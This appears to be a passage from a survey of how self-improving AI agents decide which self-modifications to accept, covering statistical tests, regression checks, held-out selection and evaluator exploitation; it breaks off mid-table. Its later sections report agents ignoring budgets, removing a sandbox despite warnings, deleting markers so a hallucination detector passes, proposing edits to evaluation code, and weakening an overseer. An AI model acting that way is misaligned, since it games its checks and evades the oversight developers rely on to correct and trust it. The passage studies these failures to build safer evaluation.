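Statistical tests normally assume that a candidate doesn't depend on the data used to test it. Most self-improvement loops violate this assumption, because the agent sees its scores or failures on the development tasks and writes its next change in response. After many rounds, a change may pass because it suits those particular tasks, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't prevent this. Wu and colleagues drew both of their ImageNet samples from one fixed pool of images. They prove that drawing new random samples keeps the test valid for accuracy on that pool, but not for accuracy on images outside it.

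Sun, Zeng and colleagues solve this problem in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) by limiting what the agent learns from the test set. With their method, REUSE, the agent finds out only which candidate was accepted, if any, and sees no scores. The search can then take only a limited number of paths. With one candidate per round, for example, three rounds have eight possible sequences of acceptances and rejections. Each sequence leads to a particular fourth candidate, which the agent would write knowing nothing else about the test set. REUSE can therefore treat all eight candidates as if the agent had written them before the test began, and divide the error budget among them.

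With $K$ candidates per round, and $p$ acceptances before round $t$, the allowance for each comparison is

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the error budget for the whole run. For eight candidates per round and $\alpha = 0.05$, the allowance in round 10 after two acceptances is about two in a billion. A candidate with no losses would need at least 29 wins to pass, so REUSE needs a large test set.

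Sun and colleagues tested it on a program that classifies types of forest. A Qwen2.5 model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the evaluation set had either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. They measured true gains on 50,000 others. The false acceptances below are totals over 30 runs:

| Rule | Gain, 2,000 examples | False acceptances | Gain, 10,000 examples | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
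| Best scorer in each round | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Parent selection as in the DGM | 3.89 points | 34 | 4.03 points | 18 |
| 5% test for each candidate, similar to PACE | 6.45 points | 4 | 7.23 points | 3 |
| Error budget split equally over all tests | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points | 0 |

With the smaller set, nearly one in five of the greedy rule's acceptances was false, yet the rule gained as much as REUSE. Most of the false acceptances must have done little damage, or later changes made up for it. The greedy rule also overfit the reused examples only mildly, and after 200 rounds its measured gain was just 0.43 points higher than its true gain. This kind of error can be much larger on an agent benchmark with 60 tasks, and Sun and colleagues have not yet tried REUSE on coding agents.

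The equal split did badly with 2,000 examples, probably because it was too strict at the start. It gave each of 1,600 possible comparisons an allowance of 0.00003, whereas REUSE allowed 0.0016 in the first round, when large gains were still available. Sun and colleagues present the equal split as similar to SGM, but SGM also gives early tests larger allowances, so this result doesn't show how SGM would have done.

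Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, limit how complex an agent may become. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family of programs can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A family with no such limit can fit any set of results, including random ones, so a good fit is no evidence of success on new examples. They prove that an agent can keep a guarantee of learning from a limited number of examples, whatever the task, if and only if the family of all programs it could turn itself into has a finite VC dimension.

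Their acceptance rule has two conditions. The candidate must belong to a family whose VC dimension is at most $K$, which the developers choose before they see the validation data. Its error rate on $n$ validation examples must also be lower than the incumbent's by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having and

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

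up to a constant factor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this margin covers the measurement error of every program in the family at once, so the loop can reuse the validation set as often as it likes. But the margin is very wide for realistic programs, as it was in the STOP theorem, which uses similar reasoning.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory predicts. Their theorem therefore concerns what developers can guarantee for every possible task, and an agent that keeps growing may still learn well on the tasks it encounters.

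### Whether a lifelong budget ends in rejecting everything

A shrinking allowance invites the objection that an agent with a lifelong budget will eventually reject every change, however good. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Wu and colleagues prove a version of it for agents that collect a limited amount of new evidence in each test. With limited evidence, a good candidate can be at most some constant $C$ times as likely to pass as a useless one. Its chance of passing the $k$-th test is then at most $C\alpha_k$, so the expected number of acceptances over an infinite run is at most

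$$\sum_k C\alpha_k \le C\delta$$

The agent will therefore accept only finitely many changes, but this limit has little practical meaning because for 512 win-or-lose observations $C$ can be as large as $2^{512}$, a 155-digit number.

An agent can also avoid the problem by running more tasks in later tests. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, to have an 80% chance of accepting a five-point gain, an agent needs about 8,100 tasks on the first test, 18,200 on the hundredth and 27,800 on the ten-thousandth. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed, so the size of the gain matters more than the number of earlier tests.

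Regulators face a similar problem with medical software that keeps learning after approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules for approving updates automatically. An update can pass these rules if it improves one of two accuracy measures and worsens the other by no more than a fixed margin. This allows a gradual decline in accuracy called bio-creep.

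One simulation tracked the share of sick patients the software detects and the share of healthy patients it clears, with a margin of five points. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated, so every two updates lowered each measure by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update only with the latest approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values. In another simulation, comparing updates only with the original version failed because, once the software had improved, an update could lose much of the gain and still pass.

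Feng and colleagues prevent this decline by comparing each update with every version approved so far and keeping an error budget. They avoid alpha-death in two ways. One rule limits the guarantee to a moving window, such as the latest 15 time steps, and returns each test's error allowance when the test leaves the window. The other grants a new allowance whenever the software proves better than its previous benchmark. Approvals can then continue indefinitely, but the rules no longer guarantee a low probability of ever approving a bad update. When updates alternately improved and worsened the software, comparing them only with the latest version gave the highest average performance, because that test was less strict.

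SGM and PACE require an actual improvement, so they let a series of small losses through only by error. But like the medical rules, they control errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, a weakness of such methods that *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. If an agent's users start giving it different work, a change that passed last month may no longer be an improvement.

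An acceptance rule can also set a ceiling on performance. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse a rule that demands a gain on tasks the incumbent fails and limits the average change on tasks it solves. To be safe, the rule treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss. It can then accept a further improvement only while the incumbent's expected score $J$ satisfies

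$$J < 1-(1-Z)\delta-\varepsilon$$

where $Z$ is the incumbent's failure rate, $\delta$ is the permitted change and $\varepsilon$ is the measurement error. If the score is simply the share of tasks solved, a permitted change of five points and an error of three points put the ceiling at about 92%.

Cai and colleagues remove this ceiling by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst. They also prove that in the worst case the number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to $1/(1-J)$. An agent that scores 99% may therefore need ten times as many runs as one that scores 90% to confirm its next improvement.

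A cautious acceptance rule can reject many possible improvements. In one experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, a language model made 288 attempts to improve an agent's scaffold. Depending on how the model generated them, between 26% and 39% met the researchers' target on separate tasks. The acceptance rule, which used 48 validation tasks, accepted only two of the 288. One rejected candidate had gained an estimated 14.6 points from tasks the incumbent had failed, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8 points and the rule required 5. Later runs on other tasks supported a real gain of at least 5.5 points.

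Those shares probably overstate how many good changes the rule missed. They come from noisy estimates on 56 tasks. The target also allowed an average change of 50 points on tasks the incumbent had solved, so a candidate could meet the target and still be worse overall.

An agent may also stop accepting changes because little improvement is left. Under the rule of Wang, Dorchen and Jin, if each accepted change must cut the error rate by at least two percentage points, an agent that starts at 40% and could at best reach 10% can accept at most 15 changes.

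This kind of test can take too long to run even before alpha-death becomes a problem. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM's budget to test scaffold edits and adds a correction for edits that change the situations the agent will later face. Sengupta leaves open whether the combination is safe and accepts that it may reject edits indefinitely. Sengupta left the test for scaffold edits out of live runs on 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks because it took too long. In those runs, the wider system solved four more tasks than a control with one strong model and five more with another, but these results don't measure how well the test works.

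## Checking that a change breaks nothing else

A statistical test can show that a candidate solves more tasks than the incumbent, but a higher total can hide new failures. Suppose the incumbent solves 30 of 60 tasks. The candidate fixes eight of the other 30 but breaks five that used to work. It now solves 33, yet anyone who relied on those five is worse off. Software engineers call a new failure of this kind a regression. Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, judges each new version of an agent by two rates:

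$$\text{regression rate} = \frac{\text{tasks that passed and now fail}}{\text{tasks that passed}}, \qquad \text{fix rate} = \frac{\text{tasks that failed and now pass}}{\text{tasks that failed}}$$

In the example, the regression rate is 5/30, or 17%, and the fix rate is 8/30, or 27%. Zhang sets no universal threshold, so developers have to decide how many regressions to accept for a given set of fixes.

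A rule that allows no regressions would reject almost every change, because agents' results vary from run to run. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, then across two runs of the same agent, an average of five tasks will pass the first time and fail the second, and another five will fail and then pass. The rule would reject an identical copy of this agent 99.7% of the time. A workable rule has to tolerate some regressions or compare results over repeated runs.

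### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, applied a non-regression rule to agents that change while they work. The agent's model and code stay fixed, but the agent can write itself rules, such as an instruction to verify the target path before any destructive action. A program that the agent can't edit determines which rules stay:

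1. After every turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 on measures such as progress on the task.
2. If progress stalls or drops, the service also checks the latest step, for example whether the agent called the right tool. A low score confirms the failure, and the system saves the session.
3. The agent reads a notice about the failure and writes a candidate rule, which applies provisionally.
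4. The system replays up to three sessions with a similar failure and up to two protected cases, with the new rule in force. A protected case is a saved session together with the measures on which it scored well.

Let $\Delta_j(s)$ be the change in measure $j$ when the system replays session $s$. The rule stays if

$$\Delta_{\text{target}}(s) \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failure case, and } \ \Delta_j(s) > -0.05 \ \text{ for every session and measure.}$$

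For example, a rule might raise task completion in a failed session by 0.30 but lower the correctness of tool calls in a protected session from 0.90 to 0.82. The system rejects this rule, whereas one that uses a weighted score, such as SICA, could accept it. The system compares each new score with the one recorded when it saved the session, so repeated small losses on the same case eventually fail the test. If it compared each update only with the previous version, it could miss this gradual decline.

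Some sessions can't be replayed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, each replay would require rebuilding the whole environment. In such cases, the system uses a weaker forward trial, which keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent over the next three sessions. If there is no earlier record, the system treats the earlier failure rate as 100%, so the rule passes if even one of the three sessions is free of the failure. A useless rule would then pass 88% of the time if the failure occurs in half of all sessions. The forward trial also doesn't check protected behaviour. On Terminal-Bench, the system accepted all 70 rules that the agents proposed.

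A final check replays every saved case with all the accepted rules applied. It fails if any measure on any case has dropped by 0.05 or more, even if other cases improved.

### What the replay test rejected

Tayebati and colleagues ran the system 16 times, using four models on AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps), Terminal-Bench and two sets of customer-service conversations. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system kept 1,244. After replay, the system accepted about 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had helped with the failure they were meant to fix but damaged protected behaviour. If the system had checked only the original failure during replay, it would have accepted about 630 rules, a third of which damaged protected behaviour.

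Some of those 211 rules may have been harmless. Replaying five sessions with four measures each gives 20 scores, any of which could drop by luck. If each score had a 3% chance of dropping by 0.05, independently of the others, the test would reject a harmless rule 46% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat the replays to see how often the verdict changed.

The test also misses real damage because it checks so few protected cases. If a rule breaks 10% of the behaviour that used to work, two randomly chosen cases have only a 19% chance of revealing the damage. Protected cases also come only from sessions that contained a confirmed failure, so the system has no record of sessions that went entirely well. About two thirds of accepted rules were never put through this test because they were accepted through the forward trial instead.

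The agents scored higher with the system than without it in all 16 comparisons, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. In the largest test, on 166 AppWorld tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, the system raised the average task-completion score from 0.701 to 0.723. The researchers did not run a version that kept every rule, so these comparisons don't measure how much the acceptance test helped. The system cost 1.72 times as much as the unmodified agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

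### Changes that pass separately and fail together

With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the benefit disappeared as rules accumulated, even though each rule had passed its own test. The agent scored 0.017 higher than the unmodified agent over the first quarter of the tasks and 0.016 lower over the last quarter, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70.

Changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. In this invented example, an agent may make at most 30 tool calls on a task:

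| Rules in force | Tool calls needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | Solved |
| Reread each file before editing it | 26 | Solved |
| Run the tests after every edit | 27 | Solved |
| Both | 33 | Failed |

The Self-Healing Harness tests a new rule with the accepted rules in force, so it could catch a conflict between two rules when the agent proposes the second. But it replays at most five sessions, which may not include the task that the conflict breaks. The cause of a failure is also hard to find once the agent has many rules. Seventy rules form 2,415 pairs, and a conflict may involve three or more rules.

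The final check on the whole set did not prevent the decline. It replays only saved failures, while the losses were spread over all the tasks. It also detects only drops of at least 0.05 on a single case, and the average loss was much smaller. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted or that the growing collection may have distracted the agent. Replaying an old session might not recreate such a distraction.

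This decline is suggestive but not conclusive. Of the five runs the researchers tracked over time, the benefit shrank in two and held steady or grew in three. A trend as strong as the one with Luna would appear by chance in at least one of five runs about 10% of the time.

### Selecting on held-out tasks

A regression test checks whether known behaviour still works, but it can't show whether a change helps on new tasks. To test that, developers can use one set of tasks to propose changes, a second to decide which to accept, and a third for the final report.

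*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, a system that rewrites an agent's written strategy, skills and procedures after analyzing its attempts at one set of tasks. RSEA then scores the new version on a separate validation set. If the new version scores at least as well as the current one, the next rewrite starts from it, so the search can move between versions with equal scores. But RSEA replaces its best version only if the new score is strictly higher. If no rewrite beats the original agent, RSEA returns the original.

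The researchers compared RSEA with methods that add written advice without a held-out check:

| Benchmark | Original agent | RSEA | Dynamic Cheatsheet, no check | Agent Workflow Memory, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 64.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 65.4% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 41.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 51.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping, score from 0 to 1) | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.136 | 0.460 |

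On WebShop, every rewrite lowered the validation score, so RSEA returned the original agent. The small difference between RSEA's WebShop score and the original agent's is therefore noise. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which skips the validation check, kept its advice and lost more than two thirds of its score. But Agent Workflow Memory also skips the check, and it did best on both τ-bench and WebShop.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed RSEA's held-out check on ALFWorld, the selected version solved 100% of the tasks used to choose it but only 66.7% of the test tasks. With the check, RSEA solved 67.3% of the test tasks, compared with 63.6% for the original agent. The check made the performance estimate much more accurate but barely changed the test score. How well it protects against harmful changes depends on how well the validation set represents future tasks, and on ALFWorld that set was part of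 a pool of only 30 tasks.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines held-out selection with a non-regression rule. An agent studies its failures on one set of tasks and proposes edits to its scaffold. The system tests each edit on that set and on a second set that the agent never sees. It accepts the edit only if the number of tasks solved falls on neither set and rises on at least one. It would reject an edit that gains five tasks on the first set and loses one on the second, even though the agent would solve four more tasks overall.

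Self-Harness improved both totals in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest overall gain was from 44.4% to 85.0%, with GLM-5 on AppWorld. The acceptance rule uses the hidden tasks in every round, so they are not an independent test of these gains. The rule also compares totals, so an edit can break one task if it fixes another in the same set. When several edits pass in one round, the system merges them without first testing the combination. If both rules from the tool-call example passed in the same round, the merged version would fail.

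Even when scaffold search improves results on held-out tasks, simpler methods given a similar budget may do just as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold search with such methods, including giving an agent more computation on each task. Scaffold search did not beat them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and its improvements carried over poorly to held-out tasks. Searching for a separate scaffold for each task worked better on interactive games, beating a simpler search by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on EdgeBench.

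### AIDE²: hidden scores for a research agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used hidden scores to improve an agent that does machine-learning research. In their system, AIDE², the research agent edits code to raise a public score on each task. When it has spent a fixed budget, it returns one solution, and the evaluator scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score:

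$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{private}}(\hat{x}_t)$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the solution that agent $a$ returns for task $t$, and $T$ is the number of tasks. A rewritten agent becomes the incumbent only if its grade is the highest so far. This is greedy acceptance, but the agent under test can't see the score that determines whether it stays.

Over eight days, AIDE² tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a rule based on public scores could have accepted them.

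Only the research agent is unaware of the private results. The agent that writes the rewrites sees the grades, and after 99 rewrites the winner may suit these tasks or have been lucky. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the results on four outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent at step 47 | Final agent | Weco's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
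| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (improving a weather model) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains carried over even to weather forecasting, which was not among the search tasks. Most of the gains were present by step 47, and the later rewrites clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

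The final agent also wrote fewer programs that were fast only in the test. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up 38 pieces of GPU code. When the code ran inside a real training program, 55% of the starting agent's apparent speedups mostly disappeared or caused a crash, compared with 32% of the final agent's. The grade had not measured whether speedups carried over to real programs, and the researchers don't know which rewrites caused the improvement.

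The overall gain is more certain than the benefit of any single accepted rewrite. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs. AIDE² rejected several rewrites by margins this small, including one that judged solutions partly by the later solutions built on them, so it may have discarded some useful ideas.

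Testing a rewrite as a whole also lets useless parts through. The final agent has a penalty meant to avoid lucky high scores, but in the outside tests the penalty never changed which solution the agent chose. Another addition fixed a scoring script that used to crash on every case if one failed, so part of the rise in the grade may come from better scoring rather than better research.

In the main run, Weco's agent rewrote the research agent, so the research agent was not modifying itself. When the researchers gave this job to the improved agent from step 47, three runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when Weco's agent did it. The improved agent was better at research tasks, but there is no evidence that it was better at improving research agents.

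### Keeping variants with different strengths

A strict non-regression rule can leave a search unable to improve further, because the next improvement may require temporarily breaking something. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SpecForge* when improving written specifications from which a language model generates code. The model reads all the specifications together, so clarifying one function's description can change the code for another. When the researchers revised one description at a time, in random order, the share of tests passed fluctuated between about 45% and 54%.

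Their solution is to keep variants that do well on different functions. Let $\phi_i(v)$ be the share of function $i$'s tests that variant $v$ passes. Variant $v'$ Pareto-dominates $v$ if

$$\phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v) \ \text{ for every } i, \ \text{ and } \ \phi_i(v') > \phi_i(v) \ \text{ for at least one } i.$$

In other words, $v'$ is better somewhere and worse nowhere. SpecForge stores a new variant unless a stored one dominates it, and removes any stored variant that the new one dominates. Suppose a program has three functions:

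| Variant | Reading data | Converting units | Writing a report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The archive keeps both A and B because neither dominates the other. C dominates A and replaces it, but B stays because it converts units much better than C. Greedy acceptance would keep only C and lose B's progress on unit conversion.

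SpecForge chooses which variant to revise next by giving one credit for each function to the variant that does best on it, splitting ties equally. Variant C leads on two functions and variant B on one, so SpecForge picks C two thirds of the time and B one third.

Cheng and colleagues tested SpecForge on 247 functions and classes from 20 Python modules. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the generated code passed every test for 94.9% of them, compared with 90.4% for DocSearch, a similar method that follows a single sequence of revisions and accepts each one only if nothing gets worse. Averaged over five models, SpecForge's pass rate was 5.7 percentage points higher. The two methods also differ in other ways, but in a test on ten modules with GPT-4o, removing the Pareto archive from SpecForge lowered its score by 5.2 points. Removing the rule for revising functions in the right order lowered it by 18.6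 points.

SpecForge improves specifications rather than an agent's own code, and its archive would work less well on a typical agent benchmark. If two equally good agents get different results on ten of 60 tasks, the chance that one of them does better on all ten is 0.2%. Almost no variant would dominate another, so the archive would keep nearly everything, as the DGM does. A variant could also stay in the archive because it solved one task by luck.

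A Pareto archive doesn't guarantee that the final version breaks nothing, either. SpecForge returns the variant that gets the most functions completely right, but other variants in the archive may do better on some functions.

### The cost of stricter checks

Each extra check makes a good change more likely to be rejected. If a harmless change has a 98% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it passes all 20 of a set of 20 checks 67% of the time, but all 60 of a set of 60 only 30% of the time. A wider tolerance or repeated runs would let more good changes through, but a wider tolerance would also let through larger losses, and repeated runs would take more compute.

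Damage that affects few tasks is especially expensive to find. To have a 95% chance of catching a change that breaks 10% of previously working tasks, a developer needs to check 29 of those tasks, even if every result is perfectly reliable. If the change breaks 1%, the developer needs to check 299. At the DGM's SWE-bench prices, running 299 tasks would cost about $1,700 for each candidate.

Developers can save money by matching the checks to the harm a change could cause. A change to how an agent deletes files needs many more tests than a change to the wording of a progress message, which may need only a few. Self-Harness likewise notes that higher-stakes changes would require stronger tests than its own pass-rate rule.

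## Changes that exploit the evaluator, and what the agent may not edit

Stricter checks help only if the evaluator measures what the developers want. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 60 development tasks, then makes a change that exploits a fault in the scoring code. The evaluator now scores it as having solved all 60.

Greedy acceptance would make this candidate the incumbent, and no candidate that solves the tasks legitimately could score higher. A statistical test would accept it too, because the higher score isn't due to luck. The candidate passes all 30 tasks that the incumbent fails and fails none that the incumbent passes, which is enough to pass even SGM's 90th test. It would also satisfy a non-regression rule. Held-out tasks wouldn't help if the same faulty code scored them. Judging the agent by its descendants could make the problem worse, because they would inherit the exploit and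 their scores would raise the agent's estimate.

The DGM doesn't select agents with a perfect score as parents, but an agent that cheated its way to 90% would have a selection weight of 0.98 before it had any children, compared with 0.50 for an honest agent at 50%. A judge that reads the code, like the one in SIFT, might notice the exploit. Even the Gödel machine's proofs concern only the utility function its designers wrote.

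### Ignored budgets and an accuracy above 1000%

Zelikman and colleagues saw this kind of selection in STOP, where the program under revision contains the step that picks its successor. They limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function. When they didn't strictly enforce these limits, most programs kept to them at first, but the programs that ignored the limits performed better, so the loop selected them. Some variation among the programs and a rule that rewarded the score were enough to cause this, without any plan to cheat.

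GPT-4 also often removed the written limits when it revised the improver, giving simplification as the reason. In at least one proposal, it tried to set up its own access to the language model with a larger allowance.

One version of the scoring code for the parity puzzle assumed that programs would return their predictions in a particular format. When a revised program used a different format, the scoring code miscounted instead of reporting an error, and gave an "accuracy" of over 1000%. A person can see that this is impossible, but a rule that accepts the highest score will select that program. The researchers might not have noticed the bug if it had turned 60% into 85%.

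Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model would remove a safety restriction. They added a sandbox, which limits what a program can do while it runs, and put the setting that turned it on inside the code that the model was revising. Each model then wrote 10,000 independent revisions, with and without a warning not to change the setting. The table shows the share that appeared to run code outside the sandbox, with 95% intervals:

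| Model | Warned? | Share of revisions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 0.42% | 0.31% to 0.57% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.46% | 0.35% to 0.61% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0.12% | 0.07% to 0.21% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.17% | 0.11% to 0.27% |

The difference between the two rates is not statistically significant for either model, so there is no evidence that the warning helped. In the comments it wrote when it removed the sandbox, GPT-4 gave reasons such as efficiency and never mentioned a harmful aim. The researchers found these cases with a simple text search, which could miss less obvious ones.

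Even a small rate makes at least one such change likely over a long enough search. At 0.42% per proposal, the chance is 29% in 80 proposals, the number in a DGM run, and 98.5% in 1,000. If the change also makes a program faster or raises its score, the acceptance rule will favour it. These rates come from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of how often current ones would do this.

In some of SIFT's 2026 runs, Fu and colleagues still saw the model that diagnoses failures propose changes to the evaluation code, such as allowing more time or more retries, which would raise scores without improving the agent. The researchers restricted which files the agent could write to and rejected every patch that touched the evaluation code, and no such change reached their final experiments. These restrictions are more reliable than a warning because they work whether or not the model follows instructions.

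### A perfect score from a disabled detector

In the DGM, an agent cheated even though it couldn't see the scoring code. The experiment concerned a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and a plausible result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to search for an agent that would not invent tool use. They ran each variant on three SWE-bench tasks. A variant earned one point on a task if its log showed no invented tool use, and a second point if it had also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2. To tell real tool use from invented, the agent's program added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran, and the detector checked whether the model had copied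 these markers into its own text.

Two variants stood out in 150 iterations. One scored 1.67, or five of the six available points, without exploiting the evaluator. Variants in its lineage had improved the logs and then tried several remedies, such as deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run. This is a partial solution because deleting a false test report does not make the model run the test.

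The other variant scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing wrong even though the model could still invent tool results. Ranking the two variants by score would have favored the one that bypassed the detector.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents because agents cheated more often when the functions were visible, though the paper gives no rates. Hiding them was not enough, because the detector still depended on a log that the agent's own code produced. A safer evaluator would collect its own evidence. For example, the sandbox could record every command that ran, and the evaluator could compare this record with what the agent reported.

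### Safety losses that the score leaves out

An agent can also become less safe without exploiting any fault, because the evaluator doesn't measure safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution and tests for it in several kinds of self-improving agent.

In one experiment, a search method called AFlow spent 20 iterations improving an agent's workflow, the sequence of model calls it makes, on short programming problems. In another, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and saved the strategies it learned as written memory. The researchers then gave both agents requests from the RedCode-Gen benchmark to write harmful software. They also tried instructing the first improved agent to consider safety when combining answers, and the second to treat its memories as references rather than rules.

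| Agent and measure | Before | After self-improvement | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow agent: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow agent: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory agent: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory agent: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The improved workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and then had a model combine them or choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that the model tended to favor the more detailed answer, which is often the more dangerous one when the request is harmful.

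Simple arithmetic suggests that this could explain most of the decline. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and its three attempts are independent, all three will be refusals 4.8% of the time. A final step that always prefers an answer to a refusal would therefore produce a refusal rate close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that a common way to improve coding scores can remove most refusals without any change to the model.

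The memory result is harder to interpret because Shao and colleagues compared an agent that had the saved strategies in its prompt with one that didn't. Some of the decline may come from having a longer prompt about coding rather than from the strategies themselves. Both experiments used models from 2024 and 2025.

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent's behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until about round 60 and then became much less safe. Shortly before the change, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. The agent learned from this feedback to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, against the interests of the business it worked for.

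Developers could catch large declines in refusals by adding a few harmful requests to the acceptance test. The original memory agent would refuse all of ten randomly chosen requests 94% of the time, but after its decline it would do so only 0.2% of the time. Detecting smaller declines would take many more requests. The agent must also be unable to see or edit this test, or it could learn to refuse only those requests.

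### What each system keeps fixed

The cheating in STOP, SIFT and the DGM involved limits or evidence that the agent could change, or at least try to change. The systems differ in where they draw this boundary:

| System | What the agent can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver, including the step that picks its successor | Language model, scoring function and tasks |
| SICA | Its codebase, including its overseer | The outer loop and the utility formula |
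| DGM | Its own Python code | Archive, parent selection, diagnosis prompt, models and benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | The code that does tasks and the code that proposes changes | Evaluator, task data, models, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, parent selection |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents, learned evaluators and the code that proposes changes | Scoring and search code, labelled data and, until an epoch ends, the current evaluator |

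In SICA, the agent can edit all the mechanisms that oversee it. One is a language model that reviews the agent's activity every 30 seconds by default, as well as after important events. This overseer can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel its work. Robeyns and colleagues designed it mainly to stop the agent from getting stuck in loops or wandering off task.

This lets the agent build a better overseer, but the acceptance rule can also reward it for weakening the one it has. If the overseer's reviews cost 20 cents per problem, removing them would raise SICA's utility as much as solving one percentage point more of the tasks. The rule would reject the removal only if it lowered the benchmark results by more than that, and an overseer that prevents rare accidents may not affect those results at all. Two of SICA's four benchmarks are also defined inside the agent's codebase,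 so developers would need to protect those files before relying on the scores.

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine assumes a protected verification layer, which is testing machinery that the agent cannot alter. Its limit on false acceptances depends on this assumption. If an agent could reset the count of earlier tests, for example, its tenth test would get the first test's error allowance of 0.025 instead of 0.00045. The layer protects only the test procedure, so if the score is faulty, the test can still accept a useless change with high statistical confidence.

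### Hyperagents: editing the way changes are made

In *Hyperagents*, first published in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues expanded what the agent may edit. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. Instead of the DGM's handwritten diagnosis prompt, the meta agent starts with little more than access to earlier results and an instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can develop its own procedure.

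This helped on tasks other than coding. In one, the agent wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search used a walking task, and the final test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. The median test score over five runs rose from 0.060 to 0.372, similar to the 0.348 that the DGM reached with a prompt rewritten by hand for the task. When the original meta agent wrote every change, the median was 0.213, and without an archive it was 0.116. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, both reduced versions had a median of 0.

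To find out whether the meta agents had learned anything general, the researchers moved agents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then allowed 50 rounds of changes to the task agent while keeping the meta agent fixed:

| What the researchers carried over | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
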